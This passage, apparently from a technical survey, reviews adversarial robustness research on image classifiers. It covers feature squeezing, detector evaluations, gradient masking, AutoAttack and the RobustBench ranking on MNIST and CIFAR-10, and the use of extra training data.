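A harder classification task is not always harder to defend. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST. Ding's group reached 92.7% accuracy with ordinary training and 65.3% robust accuracy with adversarial training. When they kept only the outlines of the clothes, accuracy with ordinary training fell to 88.3%, but robust accuracy with adversarial training rose to 86.6%.

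### Feature squeezing

Xu's group did not recommend the cut-off as a defence by itself. An attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which people see as plain grey, and the cut-off would turn the grey picture into any digit the attacker chose. The group instead used the cut-off in a detector that classifies a picture twice, once as it is and once in a simplified or "squeezed" version, and adds up the differences between the two lists of class probabilities. The sum lies between 0 and 2. If it exceeds a limit, the detector rejects the picture as an attack. The group chose the limit so that at most about 5% of clean pictures would be rejected.

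With the cut-off as the only squeezer, the detector caught 90.3% of successful attacks on MNIST and 1.3% on CIFAR-10. The difference came from the limits. The limit on MNIST was 0.0005, because the cut-off hardly changed the classifier's output for a clean digit. The limit on CIFAR-10 was 1.9997, because the cut-off changed the output for many clean photographs by about the maximum possible amount. Gentler squeezers did much better on photographs, especially a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. The best combinations of squeezers caught 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10.

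*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), a shorter note on the median filter alone, reported detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. The detector wrongly rejected 1.7% of clean digits and 20.3% of clean photographs. Xu, Evans and Qi attributed the weaker CIFAR-10 results to their classifier, which was right only 78.3% of the time and gave unstable answers. That can't be the main reason, because the CIFAR-10 classifier in the full paper was right 94.8% of the time and the gap was no smaller.

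The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) presented an attack that takes the detector into account, and it succeeded on every picture tested from either set. It needed larger changes, whose average Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) rose from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10, where they were still too small to see. According to the paper, MNIST suits squeezing particularly well because the digits lose little when shades of grey are removed or large areas of one colour are smoothed.

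Xu's group responded by testing the same attack on their own, stricter MNIST detector. The attack succeeded on 68% of digits, but on only 1% after they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel. The 1% figure is weak evidence for the detector, because an attack designed without a limit and then clipped is likely to do much worse than one designed for the limit from the start.

### Ten detectors on two sets

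Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Their basic attack looks for a picture $x'$ close to the original $x$ that the network assigns to a wrong class $t$ of the attacker's choice:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

Here $\ell$ is large while some other class still scores higher than $t$, and the constant $c$ sets how much weight $\ell$ gets relative to keeping the change small. There is no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the measure of a defence is the average length of the change the attacker needs, which was 2.05 on MNIST without any detector.

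They gave the attacker three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and adds a term to $\ell$ that penalises detection. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector works but not its parameters. To simulate this attacker, they trained a substitute detector on other data, attacked it, and checked whether the resulting images also fooled the real one.

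Most entries in the table give the result for perfect knowledge. Principal components are the directions in which a set of pictures varies most.

| What the detector uses | MNIST: average change needed (2.05 without a detector) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| an extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 2.26 | less than 5% more change |
| a second network that sees the picture | 2.31 | less than 5% more change |
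| a second network that sees the classifier's inner layers | designed for CIFAR-10 | from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| minor principal components of the picture | caught only unaware attackers | no difference to detect |
| a classifier that sees only the main components | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network | not tested |
| principal components of the inner layers | failed against unaware attackers | failed against unaware attackers |
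| a statistical test on whole sets of pictures | failed against unaware attackers | failed against unaware attackers |
| kernel density estimation | 3.81 | failed against unaware attackers |
| random variation (dropout) | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times the change |
| blurring | no increase | no figure given |

The detector based on minor principal components relied on a quirk of MNIST that could be mistaken for a general property of adversarial examples. Its designers had noticed that attacked digits put more weight on these components than clean ones do. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this and traced it to the border pixels. These are nearly always exactly 0 in MNIST, so the last components consist almost entirely of border pixels, and the detector was picking up the slightly positive values that a typical attack gives them. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and an attacker on MNIST can leave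 the border unchanged.

#### Kernel density estimation

Feinman and colleagues had designed the detector that did best on MNIST. They reasoned that the last hidden layer of a network, just before the output, describes what is in a picture, and that an attacked picture should look out of place there among real members of its supposed class. The detector works as follows:

1. The classifier gives the picture $x$ a label $t$.
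2. The detector takes the last hidden layer's values for $x$, written $h(x)$, and compares them with those of each training picture $s$ in class $t$.
3. It averages the closeness over all of these training pictures, $X_t$:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

4. If the result is below a chosen limit, it rejects the picture.

A training picture at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance $3\sigma$ adds about 0.0001. The score is therefore high only if the picture has close neighbours in the class.

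On MNIST the detector caught attackers who did not know about it. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner made an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it using a penalty of $\max(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\ 0)$, where $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training pictures. The penalty vanishes once the attacked digit looks more typical of its false class than half of the real training digits do. The attack worked, but the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice something wrong with the digit. An attacker with only a separate 5% of the training data did equally well.

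On CIFAR-10 the penalty wasn't needed, because in 80% of cases the attacked picture already had a higher density score than the original. A detector that rejects low scores would therefore reject the originals first. Carlini and Wagner suspected that the method amounts to nearest-neighbour classification, which earlier work had found to resist attacks on MNIST. That explains the method's success on digits better than its complete failure on photographs.

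#### The dropout exception

Feinman's group had also proposed a detector based on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. The detector runs the classifier many times with different parts switched off (30 times in this test) and rejects a picture if the answers vary too much. When attackers didn't know about the detector, it caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 75% on MNIST.

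Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade the detector failed, with 60% of the attacks still detected. They then took several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and looked for a single change that fooled all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time. The detector made the necessary change 1.8 times as large on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10. They called it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, although the changes to CIFAR-10 pictures were still invisible. This makes the protection of little practical use, but the result shows that a defence can do comparatively well on photographs without succeeding on digits.

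They advised testing defences on more than MNIST. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for the time being, but expected that better defences might need to be tested on harder sets such as ImageNet. They also asked designers to use strong attacks, to include an attacker who knows the defence, and to report how many clean pictures a detector rejects.

### Was MNIST itself solved?

In 2018, Schott's group argued that MNIST was still unsolved. They would call it solved when a model had at least 99% clean accuracy and could be fooled only by digits that people might also read either way. Mądry's network had held up against attacks within its set limit on changes to the image, but attacks under a different limit made it mislabel digits that were clear to people.

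They measured the attacker's changes by the largest change to any one pixel, by Euclidean length, and by the number of pixels changed. Each cell below gives the median change needed to fool the model, followed by the model's accuracy when changes are limited to a fixed size.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Largest pixel change (budget 0.3) | Euclidean length (budget 1.5) | Pixels changed (budget 12) |
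|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 99.1% | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| network with cut-off | 98.5% | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
| Mądry's network | 98.8% | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23 / 8% | 2.3 / 80% | 22 / 78% |
| ABS with cut-off | 99.0% | 0.44 / 77% | 1.3 / 39% | 36 / 82% |

Mądry's network was easier to fool than the undefended one when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. This fits its designers' finding that it applied a threshold to pixel values, which removes small changes across the image but offers no protection against a pixel that goes from black to white.

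The Euclidean result also corrected an earlier measurement. Mądry's group had used PGD and found a median distance above 5. Schott's group got 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses the classifier's decisions instead of gradients. Thresholds probably explain why PGD missed so much, since changing a pixel well below a threshold has no effect on the loss until the pixel crosses it, so the gradient is zero. The conjecture that PGD is about as good as any gradient attack could still be true, but the example shows that a defender who tests only with gradient attacks can miss much smaller adversarial perturbations.

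Their alternative, analysis by synthesis (ABS), replaces the usual classifier with ten models that each learn to draw one digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture $G_c(z)$ of class $c$. To classify a digit $x$, the program asks how well each model can redraw it:

$$\ell_c^*(x) = \max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2 - K(z)\Big] + C$$

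The first term penalises a poor copy, $K(z)$ penalises unusual settings of $z$, and $C$ is a constant. For each class, the program tries 8,000 random values of $z$ and improves the best one in 50 gradient steps. It then picks the class with the highest score. A change of length $\varepsilon$ to the digit can alter its distance from any given drawing by at most $\varepsilon$, so the scores cannot change abruptly. The group used this limit to calculate a lower bound on the change needed to fool the model, which averaged 0.69 in Euclidean length. The bound is guaranteed only if the search finds the best drawing.

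Many of the digits that fooled ABS did look to people like something between two digits, as Schott's group had hoped. However, it took two models to achieve the claimed best results under all three measures. Plain ABS does best on Euclidean length but is nearly defenceless at a budget of 0.3 per pixel. The version with a cut-off does well on the other two measures but has no advantage over Mądry's network on length. At exactly 0.3, Mądry's network is still ahead of the cut-off version, by 88% to 77%. Schott's group called this an artefact of the budget, since the network had trained for 0.3 and would lose at 0.35. That argument is fair if the aim is to see digits as people do, but less so if the defender has stated the threat model in advance.

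ABS is also hard to attack with gradients, because it searches for its answer. The group acknowledged that this might make ABS look more robust than it was. They estimated gradients numerically, designed an attack for ABS and promised to release the trained model for others to try. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), judged ABS more robust than PGD training when changes to a picture were measured by their overall length or by the number of pixels changed, but very weak when they were measured by the largest change to any pixel. It also noted that the cut-off version works only for greyscale pictures. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the plain version labelled only 54% of clean pictures correctly.

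### Proofs instead of attacks

MNIST is still a reasonable test for verification, which means proving that no change within the budget can make a network misclassify a given picture. Such proofs take far more computation than attacks, and the amount rises steeply with network size. Digits are convenient because a network small enough to analyse can still classify them accurately.

The black and white pixels also affect how much robustness can be proved. Ding's group used a verification method by Wong and Kolter to train a network on digits rounded to pure black and white. The network had 97.65% clean accuracy, and they could prove that its error under attack was at most 3.00% on the test digits, including those it misclassified without an attack. On the original digits, which have grey edges, the same method could only guarantee an error below 37.70%. Two verification methods are therefore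 comparable on MNIST only if both use the same version of the digits.

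## CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of at most 8/255: the standard adversarial test

MNIST's black and white pixels had made weak defences look strong, and CIFAR-10 replaced it as the main test. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD that became the reference point, keeping about 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. They released their code and publicly challenged others to attack the network, so researchers could test new attacks on the same network, with the same images and the same limit on pixel changes.

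The result held up well. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy under attack of one version of the network only from 47.04% to 44.04%. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that the two best attacks on record against the network by then differed by only 0.03 percentage points. They worried that some attacks already fitted this network too closely.

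### Where the number came from

Mądry's group gave no reason for choosing 8/255, and they described better measures of how similar two pictures look as an important direction for future research. Croce and colleagues, who run the public ranking of defences called RobustBench, took the limit from earlier papers. Neither group reports an experiment showing that people still see the same object after changes of this size, so the number seems to be a convention. The lack of such evidence matters little while the best networks fail on half the pictures, but it matters more once their scores approach the share of attacked pictures that people can label correctly.

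The convention spread quickly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences, each under the limits its designers had chosen. Six of the nine were for CIFAR-10, and five of those six limited pixel changes to 0.031 (8/256, rounded).

The budget does have a practical advantage, which is visible in an experiment by Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at five different budgets and tested each version at all five, using PGD with 20 steps:

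| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

At 8/255 the ordinary network scores 0% and the best version 43%, a gap wide enough to distinguish better defences from worse ones. The four adversarially trained versions are harder to tell apart at 1/255, where their scores lie within seven points of each other.

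The table also shows that a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. The version trained at 8/255 comes last of those four at 1/255, and its clean accuracy is 11 points below that of the ordinary network. A defender who expects only tiny changes would do better with a network that scores poorly on the standard test. Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes the expected budget as an extra input. It beat the best specialised version at every budget above zero but lost 1.2 points on clean pictures. The defender still has to guess which attack is coming, though Hou and Liu report that the network also copes with wrong guesses.

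### How a defence can hide its weaknesses

PGD follows the gradient, so a defence can block it by making the gradient unreliable. Researchers call this gradient masking. Altered pictures that would fool the network still exist, but the attacker can't find them with PGD.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.73. The gradient of the usual loss is then proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, which gives the attacker a direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change which score is largest for any picture, so the classifier makes the same decisions and the same mistakes. But the probability of "dog" is now about $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient becomes exactly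 zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point and the network seems to withstand the attack.

Croce and Hein found something close to this in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and an attack on the usual loss left 79.67% accuracy, hardly less than the clean accuracy of 81.30%. Merely dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective, and a combination of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%. (The network's designers had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently used a better attack than plain PGD.)

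Athalye and colleagues found gradient masking in seven of the nine defences they examined, all from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. They left out defences that came with proofs and one that claimed to stop only black-box attackers. The seven masked their gradients in different ways, and each way needed a different attack.

Some defences passed the picture through a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. Because rounding changes the picture only slightly, the attacker can run the defence as it is and compute the gradient as if the step changed nothing. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still succeeds over many iterations. Other defences altered the picture or the network at random, which makes the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. A few ran a long optimisation on the picture before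 classifying it, and gradients computed through so many steps vanish or explode. The attacker can get around this by searching only among pictures that the optimisation would leave unchanged.

They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly with these methods. Four of the seven were CIFAR-10 defences with a budget of 0.031, and their accuracy fell to 0%, 0%, 5% and 9%. Two of these four could also include adversarial training, but the figures are for the defences without it. The training method of Mądry's group, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

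Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues pass the first two checks. A one-step attack left their network with 56.1% accuracy, about ten points more than a 20-step attack did, and PGD attacks built on a separately trained copy left 64.2%. Other researchers began to treat passing all five checks as sufficient proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the checks do not cover every kind of masking. Their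 main concern was defences that inject random noise into the network.

### Thirteen more defences

Designers responded to these failures by testing their defences with attacks made specifically for them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no designers did this in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they selected. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one.

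One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. It kept only the largest outputs in each layer, a tenth of them in the version tested, and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture could switch on a different set of outputs and make the loss jump. Its designers added adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr's group first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40 and found that the loss fluctuated with no clear trend. They then smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture at every step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives a network of this size more than 40%, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had removed nearly all of that protection.

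Another defence added noise to each picture and rejected the picture if the network's scores then changed too much. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked picture until the network gave it nearly the same scores as a real picture from a different class. The defence then caught 17% of attacks in one setting and 10% in another. It caught none when Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise.

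All the attacks used known techniques, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such attacks cannot be automated and have to be tailored to each defence.

### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein published an automatic test, which they presented as the least that any new defence should pass. They had seen that even researchers who followed published guidelines overestimated their defences, partly because they had to choose the attack's settings by hand. PGD with a badly chosen step size can miss many adversarial examples. AutoAttack leaves the user nothing to choose, and runs four attacks:

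1. **PGD that adjusts its own step size.** It starts with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it looks back at its recent steps. If fewer than three quarters of them raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better points, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It takes 100 steps in all.
2. **The same method with a different loss.** It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
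3. **FAB.** Instead of raising the loss within a budget, this attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. **Square Attack.** This one uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that bring it closer to a wrong label, for up to 5,000 queries to the network.

The loss in the second attack is a remedy for the masking in the cat and dog example. In its basic form it is

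$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. If the network multiplies all its scores by 1,000, the factor cancels and the loss is still −0.5.

The four attacks run one after another, each only on the pictures on which the earlier ones failed. A picture counts as safe only if all four fail. This is stricter than taking the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different pictures. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% under the four attacks separately, and 29.35% under all four together. Using several attacks also helps when one of them fails completely. FAB did not fool a k-Winners-Take-All network on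 any picture, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks that involved no randomness, most of them on CIFAR-10. For 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The network from Mądry's group had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04% and scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. Eight CIFAR-10 networks had higher reported scores than this network but were less robust under AutoAttack.

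### RobustBench and its entry rules

A common test let Croce and colleagues build a ranking, RobustBench. It covers several datasets and kinds of change, but its best-known table is for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. To enter, designers need a public paper on their method and must normally share the trained network. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves.

Some kinds of defence may not enter, including several that had looked promising on MNIST. A classifier's gradient must generally be non-zero, which excludes the black-and-white cut-off. The classifier must always give the same output for the same picture, which excludes defences that rely on dropout or random noise. It also must not run an optimisation while classifying, which excludes ABS, the model that redraws digits.

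The maintainers exclude such defences because no standard attack works reliably on them. Each needs its own attack, and without one the ranking would probably overstate its robustness. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised classifier had a 5–10% chance of mislabelling an unaltered picture on each attempt, so an attacker could submit the same picture until the classifier made a mistake. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the rules may bias the ranking and promised to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test. Until then, a defence's absence from the table doesn't show that it is weak.

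AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a network that satisfies the rules. The k-Winners-Take-All network on which FAB failed was originally reported to have 52.4% accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Much of the reduction came from Square Attack, which should have found little after three attacks with full access to the gradients. The maintainers therefore ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The ranking also has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

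### From 44% to 74%

Under AutoAttack, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0%. A 2019 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean against robust accuracy, scores 53.1%, and another from that year, trained with extra images, scores 59.5%. The best score rose to 65.9% in October 2020, 66.6% in March 2021, about 71% in 2023 and about 74% in 2024. It increased by almost 23 points from 2017 to 2021 and by about 7 from 2021 to 2024.

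The basic method changed little in the early years. Croce and colleagues noted that the best entries were still forms of PGD training, with additions such as more data, early stopping and weight averaging. Clean accuracy also rose, from 87.1% for the 2017 network to 92.2% for the leader in 2021, compared with about 95% for ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (2026), which adds the ordinarily trained networks that RobustBench leaves out, still found a substantial gap in clean accuracy between the two kinds of network, especially on CIFAR-100.

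The 2024 MeanSparse result needs more caution than the others from that year. MeanSparse is added to a trained network and removes small variations in its internal features around their average. It raised one network's AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%. Removing these variations may also flatten the gradient, which is one way that masking arises. Tailored attacks have lowered other defences' scores by much more than this one-point gain. The gain may still be real, but testing MeanSparse with an attack designed for it would give better evidence than AutoAttack alone.

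CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still the usual first test in 2026, even for researchers who weren't trying to break the record. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it for its main results and describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies fast adversarial training, which saves computation but can suddenly fail during a run, leaving the network without real robustness. The paper's basic method failed in about half of all runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and the networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the best earlier fast method. Four runs is a small sample, so even a method that fails half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of no failures.

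The same paper shows why the standard test is hard to replace. It follows an existing benchmark's settings exactly and takes the scores of all competing methods from that benchmark without retraining them. A researcher who chose a different dataset or limit on pixel changes would have to retrain all of those methods.

### High scores that did not last

When everyone uses the same four attacks, designers may fit their defences to those attacks, even unintentionally. Several defences with good AutoAttack scores later proved much less robust than they had appeared.

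DiffPure uses an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy falls markedly when AutoAttack uses a finer approximation of the gradient through the cleaning process. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) describes a simpler check on CIFAR-10, which gives AutoAttack 200 steps instead of 100 and more random starting points. Most scores hardly changed, but the SODEF defence lost about 9 points. Black-box attacks also did better than white-box ones against SODEF and one other defence, which is one of the five warning signs.

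The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence failed for familiar reasons. Its loss was so jagged around each picture that gradient attacks were unlikely to succeed, and part of the jaggedness disappeared when the attackers turned off the random processing. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), two existing tests would have given strong evidence of gradient masking. RobustBench's entry rules would have excluded both this defence and DiffPure because they use random processing, so their failures support those rules.

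Some designers now expect this problem. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a classifier that compares a picture's features with typical features for each class. The typical features depend partly on the other pictures in the batch and can change abruptly. Wang warns that ordinary gradient attacks would therefore make the classifier look more robust than it is, and adds attacks built on several similar networks without the abrupt changes. This is better than using AutoAttack alone, but an attack by somebody else would be more convincing, because the designers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's group broke had mostly tested their own work with tailored attacks too.

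The maintainers of RobustBench reply that tailored attacks are very useful but take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardised. In their view, AutoAttack is accurate for most networks that satisfy the entry rules, and tailored attacks complement it. They invite people to submit both tailored attacks and better general ones. This approach is reasonable if outsiders contribute, but they may not. Croce and colleagues themselves point out that an earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations and didn't receive enough of them. RobustBench at least has an AutoAttack score for each entry even if nobody submits another attack.

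### Other measures of change and new audits

On CIFAR-10, as on MNIST, a high score under one kind of limit is weak evidence of robustness to attacks under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from the CIFAR-10 ranking and reports an average gap of 23.5 points between the standard result and the worst result over several distance measures. For comparison, the record rose by about 30 points between 2017 and 2024. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise lists the failure of robustness to carry over between threat models among the main weaknesses of adversarial training.

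Attacks under other measures are also less settled, so a network can look robust because the attack is weak. For attacks that may change only a few pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) traces failures to the rule for keeping or rejecting a change, rather than to the gradient itself. The attacks are also hard to compare because researchers introduce each one with different settings and amounts of computation. Cina, Rony and colleagues built the AttackBench framework to test them under the same conditions.

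Croce and colleagues, who maintain the test, call resistance to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good score does not guarantee safety in use. They defend the measure partly on the grounds that networks trained to resist such changes have proved useful for transfer learning, where a researcher adapts a trained network to a new task, and for making a network's decisions easier to interpret.

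A single average also hides differences between pictures. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies widely between CIFAR-10's classes and is especially poor for deer. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, propose to look for the weakest cases on purpose:

1. Train a reference network and find the training pictures that lie closest to the border between two classes.
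2. Give these pictures the label of the wrong class across the border. They are the "canaries", and they make up 1% or 5% of the training set.
3. Train the defended network on the altered set, and keep the canaries whose false label it has learned.
4. Attack each of these canaries within the usual budget, trying to make the network return to the true label.

With PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 1% canaries, an ordinary attack at 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of the pictures the network had labelled correctly, while the attack on the canaries succeeded on 91.10%. Jung and Szyller take the difference as evidence that standard tests miss systematic failures.

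The gap is striking, but the two numbers measure different things. The ordinary attack pushes a correctly labelled picture towards a wrong class, while the attack on a canary pushes a mislabelled picture back towards the right one. A network trained on thousands of correctly labelled cats may learn a single cat's false label only weakly, and its correct labels could still be hard to change. The canaries were also the pictures nearest the border, so a fairer comparison would attack equally borderline pictures with their correct labels. The audit also requires control over the training data, so outsiders can't apply it to a finished network.

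*Auto-ART* offers quicker checks that work on finished networks. One ranked ten networks in much the same order as AutoAttack did, about 30 times as fast. Another detected 11 of 12 known cases of gradient masking. With only 12 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to almost 100%, so passing this test is weak evidence that a new defence is sound. A warning is more useful, because researchers can use it to decide which defences most need a tailored attack.

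## Extra training pictures: from Tiny Images to synthetic data

The networks with the best scores on CIFAR-10 were trained on far more pictures than it contains. Researchers began looking for extra pictures in 2018, when a theoretical result and an observation about overfitting both suggested that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures were too few.

### Why robust learning needs more pictures

Schmidt and colleagues trained a large network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It withstood nearly every attack on its training pictures but labelled only 47% of attacked test pictures correctly. Its accuracy on clean test pictures was about 87%, so it was mostly the resistance to attacks that failed to generalise. On MNIST, the same training produced only a small gap between accuracy on training and test pictures.

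To show that a dataset can be large enough for ordinary learning and too small for robust learning, the group analysed an idealised case, the Gaussian model. It has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A picture is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the typical picture of the first class, with values of size about 1, and the typical picture of the second class is its negative, $-\theta^*$. Every pixel also has independent random noise $z$ of size $\sigma$, which may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner flips the sign of the pictures from the second class, averages all $n$ training pictures into one list of weights $w$, and labels a new picture $x$ by the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$.

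This learner needs only one training picture to reach at most 1% error on clean pictures. If an attacker may change every pixel by $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ pictures, unless $\varepsilon$ is very small. Schmidt's group also proved that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ pictures, every learning method does little better than guessing against such an attacker, however much computing power it has.

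Extra training pictures help by averaging out noise in the classifier's weights. Take $d = 3{,}072$, as in a tiny image, with $\sigma = 4.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. After one training picture, a new picture's score averages about 3,070 in favour of the correct class, with a random spread of about 1,150, so fewer than 1% of pictures get the wrong label. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit noisy weights as easily as meaningful ones, lowering the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, about 2,800. This raises the error to roughly 40%. After 20 training pictures, much of the noise has averaged out, so the attacker can lower the score by only about 900. The spread also falls to about 350, and hardly any attack succeeds.

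The proof for all learning methods uses a single change per class. The attacker makes the best possible estimate of $\theta^*$ from the training pictures and subtracts it from pictures of the first class. When there are few training pictures, this estimate is small enough to fit within the budget, and subtracting it removes all the information the learner could use to classify the pictures. The same change therefore works against every classifier trained on the same pictures.

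The theorem is about two clouds of random noise, so it can't tell us how many photographs a robust network needs. SVHN, which has more than 600,000 pictures, provides some evidence about real images. When Schmidt's group trained on larger and larger portions of it, clean accuracy stopped improving much earlier than robust accuracy did. To find out whether CIFAR-10 was simply too small, researchers needed more pictures like the ones in it.

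### Half a million pictures from Tiny Images

Labelling pictures by hand is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that in the Gaussian model the extra pictures don't need labels from people. A classifier trained on a few labelled pictures is already accurate on clean ones, so it can give the rest labels, known as pseudo-labels. Carmon's group proved that robust learning then requires more unlabelled pictures but no more labelled ones. If only half of the unlabelled pictures belong to the two classes and the rest are irrelevant, the learner needs about four times as many in total.

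For CIFAR-10, the obvious place to look was Tiny Images, the web collection from which its pictures came. Most pictures there show something other than CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the group selected pictures with a network:

1. They trained a network with eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. Its examples of "everything else" were a million random pictures found under nouns that had supplied nothing to CIFAR-10. The network could tell CIFAR-10 pictures from other tiny images 93.8% of the time.
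2. They removed every picture within an $\ell_2$ distance of 2000/255 (about 7.8) of a CIFAR-10 test picture. This left 65.8 million of the 79.3 million candidates.
3. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 pictures about which the network was most confident.
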